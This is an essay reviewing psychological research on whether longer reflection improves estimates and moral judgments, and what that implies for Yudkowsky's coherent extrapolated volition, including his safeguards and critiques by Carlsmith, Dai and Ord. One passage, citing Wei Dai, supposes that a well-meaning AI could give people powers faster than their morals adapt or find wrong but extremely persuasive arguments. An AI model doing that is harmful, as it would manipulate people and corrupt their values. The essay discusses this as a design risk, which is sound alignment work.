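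A single guess after practice was also better than any number of guesses without it, whether by one person or many. The practice supplied the right answer, which repeated guessing can't do. Twelve rounds of counting stars don't make someone an expert in the usual sense, but if the pattern holds for real experts, they have less to gain than beginners from asking themselves again and would do better to ask a colleague.

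### A standard that drifts

In the formula, extra guesses can become useless but never harmful. That changes if the thinker's standard drifts, so that each round of thought slightly shifts what they count as a good answer. As an illustration, suppose this adds an error of δ²T, which grows with each round:

b² + τ² + σ²/T + δ²T

The error is smallest when the noise removed by one more round equals the drift it adds. Setting the derivative, −σ²/T² + δ², to zero gives T = σ/δ. If σ is 3 and δ is 0.1, the best stopping point is 30 rounds. With b² and τ² as before:

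| Rounds | Noise | Drift | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 0.01 | 22.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 14.00 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 13.60 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 14.09 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 9.00 | 22.01 |

After 900 rounds the thinker is no better off than after one. Anything from 10 to 90 rounds is nearly as good as 30, so the exact stopping point matters less than how the standard drifts. The term δ²T applies when the standard wanders at random. If it moved steadily in one direction, the error would grow more like δ²T², and the best stopping point would be about eight rounds.

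The value of δ here is invented, but if judgments really drifted, the correlation between a person's answers would keep falling as more time passed between them, and later answers would be less accurate than earlier ones. Neither happened in the casino data, where the correlation levelled off at about 0.5 after several weeks and players' later guesses were better than their first. Carragher and Hancock likewise found that people were about as accurate in the third round of their test as in the first, even when the rounds were spread over three weeks.

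Guesses about how many pearls are in a glass are a poor test of drift, because there is little reason to expect them to drift and the players did not spend the weeks between guesses deliberating. A better test would randomly assign people to reflect on a question for different lengths of time, over months, and compare them with people who only wait. If deliberation causes drift, the answers of those who reflect should keep moving away from where they started. The women in the poster experiment seem to have returned to their old tastes within weeks, so their change of mind was probably not drift. Tesser and Conlee's finding that attitudes became steadily more extreme over three minutes looks more like drift, although later work suggests that this trend can reverse. For a question without a right answer, such as what a person should value, the test could show whether answers move but not whether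 they get worse.

### Guessing again and reasoning further

Estimating a number again differs from reasoning further about it. A casino player who looks again at the glass repeats the same method, while one who counts the pearls in one layer and multiplies by the number of layers uses a new method, which may not share the old bias. The formula treats b and τ as fixed, but reasoning can change them, for better or worse. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, someone who only guesses again will probably still say 10 pence, but someone who checks the answer will notice that a 10-pence ball and a £1.10 bat cost £1.20 together.

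The psychologists Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig told people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a second estimate. Scientific American's *You Know More than You Think* reports that averaging the two estimates achieved about half the gain of averaging with another person's estimate, while simply guessing again did little.

Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, compared two ways of making a second estimate. The 285 participants estimated quantities such as the lifespans and brain weights of animals. One method was to assume that the first estimate was wrong. The other, which was new, was to think of two similar animals, estimate their values, and use those to revise the first estimate. The new method reduced errors by about 3% on average, more than the first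 did, but the order reversed when the researchers left out the participants with the largest and smallest gains, so it is unclear which method is better. With either method, averaging a person's first estimate with a stranger's beat averaging it with their own second estimate more often than the reverse.

The reasoning here was still very brief, so the results show only that a few prompts do not remove much systematic error. The prompts also did little to improve people's sense of how wrong they might be. Gomilsek and colleagues asked people to give a range around each estimate that would contain the right answer nine times in ten. The ranges contained it only about three times in ten on both attempts. People who misjudge the size of their errors this badly will find it hard to tell whether thinking again would remove them.

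## Whether reflection improves moral and philosophical judgments

Moral judgments can't be checked against a known correct answer. Holland Casino knew how many pearls were in its glass, so researchers could check whether a person's second guess was better than the first. If someone thinks for an hour about whether to kill one person to save five and then changes their mind, researchers can't check in the same way whether the new answer is better.

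Researchers mostly get around this problem by testing whether reflection (as philosophers often call careful deliberation) removes influences that almost everyone considers irrelevant. For example, a person's judgment of how wrong an act is should not depend on which of two cases they read first, or on whether the question mentions the people who will survive or the people who will die. If reflection weakens these influences, it probably improves judgment, even if the right answer is unknown. But this tests only consistency, so people can pass without judging well.

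### Philosophers, trolleys and a fifteen-second wait

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave this test to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers should be unusually good at this test.

Every participant read two versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing the death of one. One was the switch case, where the person diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills someone. The other was either the push case, where the person shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or the drop case, where the person uses a lever to drop someone into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely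 morally bad).

Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case, and could then take as long as they liked. They were told to consider arguments on both sides, and how they would respond to variants of the case or other ways of describing it. They seem to have thought longer, since they typically took 98 seconds over the first case, compared with 49 for the other half. The philosophers also had a good chance of guessing what was coming, because most of them knew the trolley problem.

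The order of the cases still affected the ratings:

| | Average rating if read first | Average rating if read second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

People who had just condemned pushing the hiker seem to have carried some of that disapproval over to the switch case. When the switch case came second, 45% rated the two cases the same, compared with 24% when it came first. This is awkward for philosophers, who use these cases to argue about whether the two acts differ morally.

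Neither reflection nor training in philosophy detectably reduced the order effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem, or who said they already had a stable opinion about it, were no less affected than the rest. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the share rose only from 42% to 52%, though this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

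The first case may bring up a consideration that is relevant to the second and that the reader had missed. But the people in the reflection group were supposed to imagine variants before they answered. If they had done this thoroughly, the order of the cases would have mattered much less.

The other test varied the wording of two scenarios. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Some participants read that Program A saves 200 of them for certain, while Program B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Others read about the same programs described by the number of deaths, so that 600 people die under Program A. The second scenario, about a nuclear meltdown, had the same structure.

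In the first scenario they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths and 32% when it mentioned survivors, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. At least 47% of the philosophers would therefore have chosen differently under the other wording. The reflection group spent about 77 seconds on this scenario, compared with 45 for the other participants, but the wording influenced both groups about equally. By a rough calculation, the experiment would probably have detected a reduction of about a third in the effect of wording, but it could have missed a smaller one.

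The psychologist David Mandel has argued that this pattern may be reasonable. If people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600, then the certain option is better in the first version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second scenario each person read. Instead, choices in the second scenario moved towards those people usually make under the first scenario's wording. Experts on framing effects would also know that the numbers are meant to be exact, yet they showed the effect too.

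Reflection did change some judgments. In the reflection group, 39% gave both trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others, and reflection made people judge the drop case more harshly. People who reflected therefore distinguished between the cases more often, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much. The extra distinctions are an improvement only if the cases differ morally, which philosophers dispute.

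Irrelevant influences on judgments about cases may also affect judgments about principles. Of the philosophers who had read the push case, 22% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than doing so impersonally, compared with 32% of those who had read the drop case. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the order of the cases changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. The 2015 study did not replicate that result, so the evidence is mixed. If the order of cases does affect which principles philosophers accept, a theory based on a philosopher's reactions to cases may depend partly on the order in which they considered them.

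### Does a minute of thought change people's answers?

Experimental philosophers have found that ordinary people's answers to philosophical cases can depend on irrelevant details. Some philosophers reply with the "reflection defense", which holds that these studies record snap judgments, whereas philosophy relies on careful ones. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested the defense's assumptions that reflection changes people's answers and brings them closer to those philosophers generally accept.

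More than 1,800 members of the public took part in five experiments, using four cases on which most philosophers agree:

- Wanda reads the correct time from a station clock that stopped days ago. Philosophers say she doesn't know the time, but many other people say she does.
- Kate has studied for a history exam, but her mind goes blank. Without much conviction, she writes that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, which is right. More than 80% of people said Kate knew this, but only about 30% of those asked whether she believed it said yes. Most philosophers think that nobody can know something without believing it.
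- The head of a film studio adopts a profitable policy after hearing how it will affect the artistic quality of the films, which he doesn't care about. People are more willing to say he knew about the effect if it was bad than if it was good. Philosophers think this should make no difference.
- John has learned that a man called Gödel proved a famous theorem, but Gödel actually took the credit for his friend Schmidt's proof. Most philosophers say that when John uses the name "Gödel", he means the man who took the credit.

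Kneer and colleagues tried to make people reflect in four ways and compared each with a group that simply read the case and answered.

| How they encouraged reflection | Result |
|---|---|
| A wait of 40 to 60 seconds, with advice to read slowly and imagine variations | No detectable change in any case |
| A promise of double pay for the right answer | No detectable change, except in a repeat of the clock case, where people moved away from the philosophers' answer |
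| A warning that they would have to explain their answer in detail | No significant change in any case |
| A mathematical puzzle beforehand, to encourage analytical thinking | No detectable change in any case |

The one exception may be due to chance, because when the researchers first used the clock case, the promise of money had seemed to shift answers slightly in the opposite direction. People who chose to take longer did not answer differently either. Those who said they enjoyed analytical thinking gave much the same answers as everyone else.

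The experiments could have missed small effects, but the public's answers about Kate and the film studio were so far from the philosophers' that a small effect would not have brought them into agreement. A more serious problem is that participants who had to wait 60 seconds may not have spent that time thinking. Agreement with philosophers is also a doubtful test of whether an answer is correct, since other people may use the word "know" more loosely. The results show that a little extra time or encouragement rarely changes these answers, but not that the answers are wrong.

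Kneer and colleagues suggest that reflection corrects mistakes that people can recognise by their own standards. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, people can check their answer by adding up the prices. Someone who thinks Wanda knows the time has no similar check, so they mostly use further thought to find reasons for the answer they already have. This explanation is plausible for confident judgments about knowledge and names. It fits the trolley cases less well, because reflection did change people's ratings there.

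### Years of training

Philosophers can also argue that good judgment comes with years of training, not with an extra minute of thought. The philosopher Timothy Williamson offers a modest version of this "expertise defense." He compares philosophy students to law students, who learn to apply general concepts to particular cases with attention to detail. He does not claim that philosophers surpass undergraduates by as much as chess grandmasters surpass beginners. On this view, philosophers can share some common biases and still judge cases better than other people on the whole.

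Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, looked for such an advantage by testing five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, Carl can make loud noises to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some people read that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" the swimmers being saved, while others read a version that ended with the fisherman being killed. The wording had a significant effect on laypeople but not on philosophers. Philosophers were still influenced by the wording of a problem like the one about the disease.

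Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage in some cases, but that nobody can tell which ones by reflection alone. Their results may not support even this limited advantage, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the groups differ. Across all five scenarios, the difference between philosophers and laypeople was not significant.

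If philosophers do judge better, it may be because people who already think carefully are more likely to choose philosophy, rather than because of their training. In a review, Prinzing and Vazquez found that philosophers are on average more reflective, more open-minded and better at logical reasoning than other people, but found little evidence that studying philosophy had made them so. In 2025 the same researchers published a study of more than 600,000 American graduates in which philosophy students had improved more than others on tests of verbal and logical reasoning. This strengthens the case that philosophical training improves reasoning, but such tests have right answers and do not measure moral judgment.

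Researchers have to follow the same students over time to separate the effects of training from those of selection. At the University of Warsaw, 226 undergraduates in philosophy and cognitive science answered questions about ten philosophical cases at the start of each semester and once more after finishing their degree, although many missed some rounds. Their answers, combined with how confident they felt, gave scores from −5 to +5.

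The largest changes came after the first semester, when the philosophy students took a course on knowledge. The course covered cases like the stopped clock, and their average score on one such case moved by about 1.6 points towards the philosophers' usual answer. Their answers also changed sharply in a case about a driver who sees a real barn in an area full of fake ones. The cognitive science students' answers to both cases hardly changed.

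The philosophy students' answers changed much less on another case about knowledge that the course did not cover, in which a man has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature without his knowing why. If they had learned a general skill for judging what counts as knowledge, it should have affected their answers to this case too. They had probably just learned the accepted answers to the cases they discussed in class.

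Moral training had even less lasting influence. In one well-known case, a person wakes up attached to a famous violinist, who will die if the person disconnects. During the year they took ethics, the philosophy students moved about a point towards the view that the person has a duty to stay attached, the opposite of the conclusion the case was designed to support. By the next semester, they had moved back about as far.

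Selection does not seem to explain the changes, because students who left the study early had initially answered much like those who continued. But the comparison group also took some philosophy courses, and three years may be too short to develop expertise. The study also did not test whether training makes students less sensitive to order or wording. It is therefore better evidence that people can learn philosophers' conclusions than that philosophical training improves their judgment.

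Experts outside philosophy usually need clear feedback to improve. A chess player who makes a bad move may lose the game, and a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. A philosopher who misjudges the trolley problem gets no such correction. Colleagues may object, but they may share the same bias.

### Good arguments and time to consider them

In the experiments on order and wording, people had to find the relevant considerations themselves. Reflection might help more when someone gives them a good argument. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tested this with a story about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex. Most people find this wrong but struggle to say whom it harms.

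The participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the couple's incest was acceptable. The strong argument was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it can produce unhealthy children, which is not a danger if the couple use contraception. The weak one was roughly that the act adds to the amount of love in the world. People who had to answer immediately were about equally accepting whichever argument they had read. Among those who had time to think, the ones who had read the strong argument were more accepting than the ones who had read the weak one.

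This is better evidence of improvement than a change of mind alone, because time seemed to help people tell a good argument from a bad one, but the experiment had only 142 participants in four groups. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications with 347 and 717 Czech students, who had either no extra time or two minutes to think about the argument. In the first replication, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made a difference. In the second, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which extra time did not increase. Czech students may differ from the original participants in a relevant way, but the larger samples make chance a more likely explanation for the original result.

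In another experiment, Paxton and colleagues had some people take the Cognitive Reflection Test before judging moral dilemmas. These people gave more utilitarian answers, meaning they were more willing to accept harm to one person for a greater total benefit. According to a well-known theory, people's quick emotional reaction is to reject such harm, and they accept it only after weighing it against the benefits.

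Later evidence does not consistently support this theory. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* cites some experiments in which time pressure made people less utilitarian, some in which it made them more utilitarian, and some in which it had no effect. *Beyond Trolleyology* finds the evidence similarly mixed and criticises researchers for citing it selectively. When Bago and De Neys used their two-response method on moral dilemmas, most people who gave a utilitarian answer after deliberating had already given it in their hurried first response.

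The difficulty is partly that a single answer can have several causes. A person who refuses to push the hiker may care about the rule against killing, or may just prefer not to act. Newer methods separate these motives by adding dilemmas in which the rule calls for action. As its title indicates, the first of these two articles reports that thinking about reasons makes people more sensitive to moral norms. One would not expect this if deliberation mainly led people to weigh costs and benefits.

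Even if reflection consistently led people to more utilitarian answers, that would not settle whether it improves moral judgment. A utilitarian would welcome the change, but a philosopher who thinks some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences would consider those answers mistaken.

### Does deliberation make people more selfish?

Some researchers have suggested that deliberation makes people behave worse towards others. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people share more when they decide quickly. They used a game in which four players each receive some money and can put any part of it into a common pool. The experimenters double the pool and divide it equally, so each €1 contributed gives every player 50 cents. The contributor loses 50 cents, and the other three gain €1.50 in total.

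People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least that long. Rand and colleagues suggested that most people cooperate by habit because they learn in daily life that cooperating benefits them. They also suggested that people notice only when they stop to think that they can earn more in this game by keeping their money.

In a preregistered study published in 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories. The figures show how many percentage points more of their money people contributed under time pressure than after a delay.

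| | Original experiment | 21 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who kept to the time limits | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |

The original analysis left out people who broke the time limits. In the replication, about two-thirds of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while fewer than one in ten people in the other group answered too early. Leaving these people out means comparing the fastest third of the time-pressure group with nearly all of the other group. If people who naturally decide fast are also more generous, those left in the time-pressure group will contribute more even if time pressure has no effect.

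Only the comparison that includes all participants, whether or not they met the deadline, keeps the groups similar, and it showed no effect. So many people missed the deadline that it may still have had a modest effect on those who met it. But the experiment gives no good reason to think that deliberation makes people more selfish. Similarly, Krajbich and colleagues found that slower generous choices were no evidence that generosity needs reflection.

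Deliberation may also affect different parts of moral behaviour differently. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* reports two experiments in which people could cooperate with a partner and then punish the partner. Cooperators were less likely to punish partners who had not cooperated when they were under time pressure, and more likely to when they were delayed and encouraged to deliberate. Deliberation also increased hypocritical punishment, in which people who had not cooperated punished partners for doing the same. People cooperated less in the group that deliberated, but this is hard to interpret because the delay mainly applied to the decision to punish.

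### Reflection over years and with other people

In most of these experiments, people reflected for only a minute or two, which is little time for a hard moral question. Someone who thinks about such a question for years will also learn new facts, hear objections and perhaps meet people it affects. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that even finding out what people really think about a case takes a dialogue in which a philosopher varies the examples and draws out the implications of each answer.

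Kneer and colleagues reply that philosophers themselves rarely go through such a dialogue before judging a case. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the idea to defend philosophers' ordinary methods, but it is not evidence that dialogue fails to improve people's judgments, and their experiments did not include dialogue. Similarly, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested experts with years of experience, but their experiment could not show how those people would have answered without that experience.

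The short experiments are still relevant to longer reflection. If order and wording affect specialists who have discussed a problem for years, then time and familiarity alone do not reliably remove these effects. A specialist might remove them by deliberately comparing both orders and both descriptions, but 15 seconds and a suggestion to consider variants were apparently not enough to make people do this.

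A months-long experiment like the one that could test for drifting standards would also show whether study and discussion make people less sensitive to order and wording, and whether people who start with opposing views come to agree. Agreement within a single group would be weak evidence that reflection improves judgment, since the Warsaw students also moved towards a common answer, probably because they had the same teachers. The evidence would be stronger if separate groups, with different teachers and different opening arguments, reached the same view independently.

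Reflection might not improve moral judgments. Suppose two groups spend a year discussing the same moral arguments in opposite orders, and each builds its later conclusions on its earlier ones. If they finish with different views, reflection itself has produced an order effect. Each group may be fully satisfied with its conclusions and not realize that it would have reached different ones had it started with different arguments.

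## What the evidence implies for extrapolated volition

An AI that extrapolated a person's moral views would face the same problem as the two discussion groups, since the order of the arguments might change the wishes it arrived at. The research on deliberation suggests an argument against Yudkowsky's assumption that more thinking time generally improves what a person wants:

1. As people deliberate for longer, the returns shrink and sometimes turn negative.
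2. The extrapolated thinker deliberates as people do.
3. So added subjective time does not reliably improve the person's volition.

This conclusion requires cases in which further thought makes judgments worse or fails to remove errors. Shrinking returns alone don't support it, because if the nine-hundredth year of thought improves Fred's wishes only slightly, he is still better off and has given up nothing. If long thought makes judgments worse, an AI should avoid it. If it only fails to remove some errors, an AI can safely use it, but Fred shouldn't expect too much from it.

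### How much harm the experiments found

Most of the famous findings of harm are weak evidence about thinking time.

| Claim | Later evidence | Relevance to a long extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| People choose better after distraction than after deliberation | The large advantage disappeared in a much bigger experiment | None |
| Deliberation makes people selfish | The effect disappeared in 21 laboratories when the analysis included everyone | None |
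| More options make choices worse | The average effect is near zero, though overload may occur under some conditions | Weak, since few experiments varied the time |
| Listing reasons spoils choices | Nobody appears to have published a large replication | Possible harm from one way of thinking |
| Describing a face makes it harder to recognise | Many laboratories reproduced the effect | Harm to memory within minutes |
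| Opinions become more extreme with thought | The trend can reverse when people think for longer | Possible harm, though an extreme opinion may be right |

The evidence that extra time fails to remove some errors is better. Forcing people to wait did not help them solve trick puzzles. The order of the trolley cases influenced philosophers equally whether or not they had reflected. In the casino contests, no number of repeated guesses would have removed a player's stable bias.

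The first premise is therefore more plausible if it claims only that judgments often stop improving while some error remains. The conclusion still follows for people whose main errors persist in this way, but it no longer implies that a longer extrapolation would make their wishes worse.

### From minutes to years

The second premise is harder to test. When a reader asked how extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky described an ideal that the AI would try to approximate. It would add knowledge to a person's mind, have the person sit and think for a year, and see what their opinion would be after growing up for fifty years. Most of the experiments were very different:

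| | In most experiments | In the extrapolation | Effect on the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Seconds or minutes | Years | Could help or hurt |
| Tiredness | People get tired and bored | The AI could leave this out | Helps |
| Memory | People forget what they saw | The thinker could remember everything | Mostly helps |
| Notes | Usually none | As many as the thinker wants | Helps |
| New information | Little or none | Comes from "knew more" | Helps, but not if the AI adds only time |
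| Discussion | Usually none | Comes from "grown up farther together" | Helps, but not if the AI adds only time |
| Freedom to stop | Varies | The AI or its designers set the length | Could help or hurt |

Someone who deliberates for a year has time to try a new method, like the casino player who estimates the number of pearls by counting one layer and multiplying by the number of layers. But small shifts in their standards also have time to add up. Nobody has randomly assigned people to think about a question for a year, so there is no direct evidence about which effect is larger.

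A better memory would have helped the students who could not look up which car had good mileage. But the women in the poster experiment seem to have returned to their old tastes after they forgot the reasons they had listed, so a thinker who never forgets might hold on to a bad reason for fifty years.

Discussion could make the largest difference. A second person's guess removes errors that one's own second guess does not, and people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI should not extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell, and wants it to predict how people would influence one another. However, thinking faster does not provide this discussion. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than everyone else's would finish a year of thought in under nine hours, leaving other people little time to respond.

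The freedom to stop matters because people tend to stop when they feel sure. In the model of Omar's views on capital punishment, he felt sure when he was most one-sided. An AI could extend his thinking past that point, but then someone else has to decide when he has thought enough.

An AI might also predict a person's conclusions without simulating their thoughts in detail. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. Predicting conclusions this way doesn't avoid the second premise, because an accurate prediction includes the effects of people's mistakes. To leave out the mistakes, the AI would need a standard of good reasoning that doesn't depend on what people would actually think.

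Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make this kind of proposal precise. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out the right values instead of a list of them. Christiano's version relied on a hypothetical human aided by a computer. In principle, a program that ran for an extremely long time would calculate how good an outcome was. He didn't consider this an adequate solution, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He later mentioned, as a fairly minor concern, that it involved the decisions of hypothetical humans very unlike existing ones. That concern deserves more weight, since all the evidence about deliberation comes from existing humans.

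### What Yudkowsky's safeguards can catch

Yudkowsky answers the second premise directly by extending "thought faster" to thinking smarter. A smarter thinker might notice that two descriptions of a disease programme mean the same thing, or hold all the features of four cars in mind at once. But the philosophers' answers to the disease problem showed that ability does not protect people from every error.

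His other safeguards limit how much an AI relies on an extrapolated wish. He defines three quantities that reduce its authority:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the wish is. A person who has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow has some spread.
- **Muddle** is how far the person contradicts themselves. An example is someone who would not want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't.
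- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a lot of education and argument, but the wish would then seem obvious. At a long distance, they could not understand it at all.

If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open rather than guess, and either call a programmer or shut down safely.

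Measuring spread and muddle is a good way to detect the effects of order and wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had to compare different philosophers because one person can't read the same cases fresh in both orders. An AI could predict how one philosopher would judge the cases in each order. If the predicted judgments differed, neither would clearly be what the philosopher wanted.

These measures are much worse at detecting errors that always go in the same direction. If all extrapolated versions of a person share a bias, as the casino players did, there is no spread by which to detect it. If most of humanity shares the bias, people's wishes will agree more closely, and Yudkowsky's proposal gives more weight to wishes people agree on.

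Distance can also be misleading. The women who switched to a humorous poster had easily stated reasons that they agreed with at once, so their new preference was at a short distance. A longer extrapolation would help here, since an AI that looked a few weeks further ahead might have predicted their regret. But the women seem to have recovered because time passed, not because they thought more about the posters.

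Yudkowsky gives very distant future selves more power to veto than to command, to guard against strange results. Suppose there is an 80% chance that these selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This limits the harm from drifting values, since a self whose values have drifted can't easily force its new goals on anyone. It could still block something good, though, and a veto can do harm if the present situation is bad.

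Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules while writing the document. He worried that they would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He therefore treated them mainly as rules that people might choose later, and said that the first version might include them only if they didn't get in the way. A defender of the proposal can't assume that the rules would apply from the start.

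The last safeguard is a possible Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. A judge could reject an obvious disaster, and recognising one is much easier than designing a good future. But a judge from the present may also reject real moral progress. Yudkowsky imagines showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000. Interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to such marriages. He doubts that he would answer ten such questions correctly. Someone who is right nine times in ten would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

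An AI that added only speed would extrapolate a person who has a long time to think but only their present knowledge, abilities and habits. The extra time should help with problems like getting the banana, where people can recognise a better solution once they think of it. It is much less likely to help with a bias they can't detect by their own standards, and the experiments give no reason to think that a thousand years would remove such a bias if an hour did not.

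The alternatives to extrapolation may be worse. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a genie that will return in fifty years to collect a set of moral principles, which it will enforce exactly and forever. If someone tells it to maximise pleasure, it will fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the same pleasant experience. They recommend theories that base value on what people would want under ideal conditions. The example is a good reason not to give a powerful AI any moral theory people now hold, but it does not show that longer deliberation is the right way to improve on those theories.

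### An adviser or a stranger

Some critics object that an extrapolated person would have different values from the original. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief of his tribe. With a different education, he might have become a vegetarian mathematician who only wants to understand reality. The post concludes that knowledge gives the hunter new goals rather than uncovering what he really wanted.

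The first reply to the post points out that the AI would ask the extrapolated hunter what his present self should want, not what he wants for himself now. Similarly, someone who has seen a good film can recommend it without wanting to see it again. This answers the worry that the AI would give the hunter a mathematics library. But the extrapolated hunter still uses his own values to decide what is good for his present self, and he may think that hunting is a waste of a life.

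Philosophers have debated such advisers for decades. Dorsey notes that many theories define a person's good by what they would desire under idealized conditions, such as full information or full experience. He argues that idealization can play very different roles in these theories, which both critics and defenders have overlooked. Telling Fred which box holds the diamond helps him get what he already wants, while a thousand years of thought may give him new wants.

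In a 1994 article on full-information accounts of well-being, the philosopher David Sobel questioned whether one adviser could know what every possible life is like. Some experiences are hard to convey in words, so she might have to live the lives herself. But if she lives them one after another, the earlier lives will affect how she experiences the later ones. After a life of luxury, she can't experience a simple life the way someone who has never known anything else would. Seeing the trolley cases in a different order affects people's judgments in a similar way, on a small scale.

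Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person who could take in so much information would have changed a great deal. If so, it is unclear why her reactions should determine what is good for the person she used to be. Sobel and Rosati were mainly discussing information, but a very long period of thought could raise the same problem.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. The patterns are probably not conscious, and the closest he can come to explaining their appeal is to compare them to happiness and abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe says that would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has lost touch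 with everything they both once valued.

To settle this, one would need to know which ways of improving a person are legitimate. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose:

- **Neutral standards.** Facts alone do not determine how much weight a thinker should give to simple principles and how much to intuitions about cases.
- **The person's present preferences.** These may conflict, and they may also be mistaken. Some people would choose a process that protects their current beliefs from new evidence.
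- **The preferences of an improved self.** This is circular, because one must first decide how to improve the self. Someone who becomes obsessed with paperclips through brainwashing may be grateful for the brainwashing.

He also doubts that deliberation has a natural stopping point. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, one can always ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

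Carlsmith still sees some use in extrapolation. Perhaps none of his plausible future selves would want to devote the world to eating bricks, even if they disagreed about everything else, and he could learn from that. He treats these selves as possible advisers, but thinks a person must ultimately decide which of them to trust.

This objection would remain even if long deliberation never made people's reasoning worse. If a person's considered wishes are the standard for judging what is better, there may be no fact about whether a very different later wish is better or worse than an earlier one.

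### Can reflection go permanently wrong?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, worries that people's values could become corrupted while they reflect. He raised the problem in a December 2018 post, listed on LessWrong under *Human-AI Safety*. An AI that sincerely wanted to help might give people new powers faster than their morals could adapt. While looking for what people most want, it could also find options they can't resist or arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. One commenter replied that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved.

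A simple model shows when a longer search for arguments becomes dangerous. Suppose each argument has some real quality and some misleading appeal, which vary independently by the same amount, and the thinker adopts the argument with the highest total. If both follow a bell curve, the argument chosen from ten is on average 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in real quality, and the one chosen from a thousand is 2.3 above. The longer search finds a better argument, although the thinker also overrates it by more. But if a few arguments are very persuasive but otherwise poor, a long search is likely to end with one of those.

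In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that lack of time to think is not humanity's main problem. He says people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, care a great deal about status and are easy to manipulate. He still has some hope because humans seem to have made progress on these problems over a very long period, though he finds the reasons for that progress mysterious.

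The philosopher Toby Ord, who has proposed that humanity reflect for a long time before making irreversible choices, replied that he largely agrees. He is more optimistic because of the progress people have made over the last three thousand years, often in difficult conditions. He thinks reflection should succeed if humanity removes the traps it could get stuck in and gives the process long enough, ideally thousands of years. He expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai thinks that reflection could go permanently wrong early on, or that people could end it too soon out of overconfidence.

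How much this disagreement matters depends on whether people can escape from traps. Suppose a person's present view has a 60% chance of being right, and each year of thought removes a tenth of the remaining chance that it is wrong. Each year also brings a 0.1% chance of falling into a trap, such as a persuasive but false ideology, which makes the view wrong. If nobody ever escapes, the chance that the view is right after t years is:

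P(t) = (1 − 0.4 × 0.9^t) × 0.999^t

The last column shows what happens if people escape after about a century on average.

| Years of thought | Nobody escapes | People escape after about a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 36 | 96% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% |

If reflection traps people permanently, the best time to stop is after about 36 years, and a thousand years of thought is worse than none. If people can escape, thinking for too long does little harm. These numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured how often reflection traps people or how often they recover.

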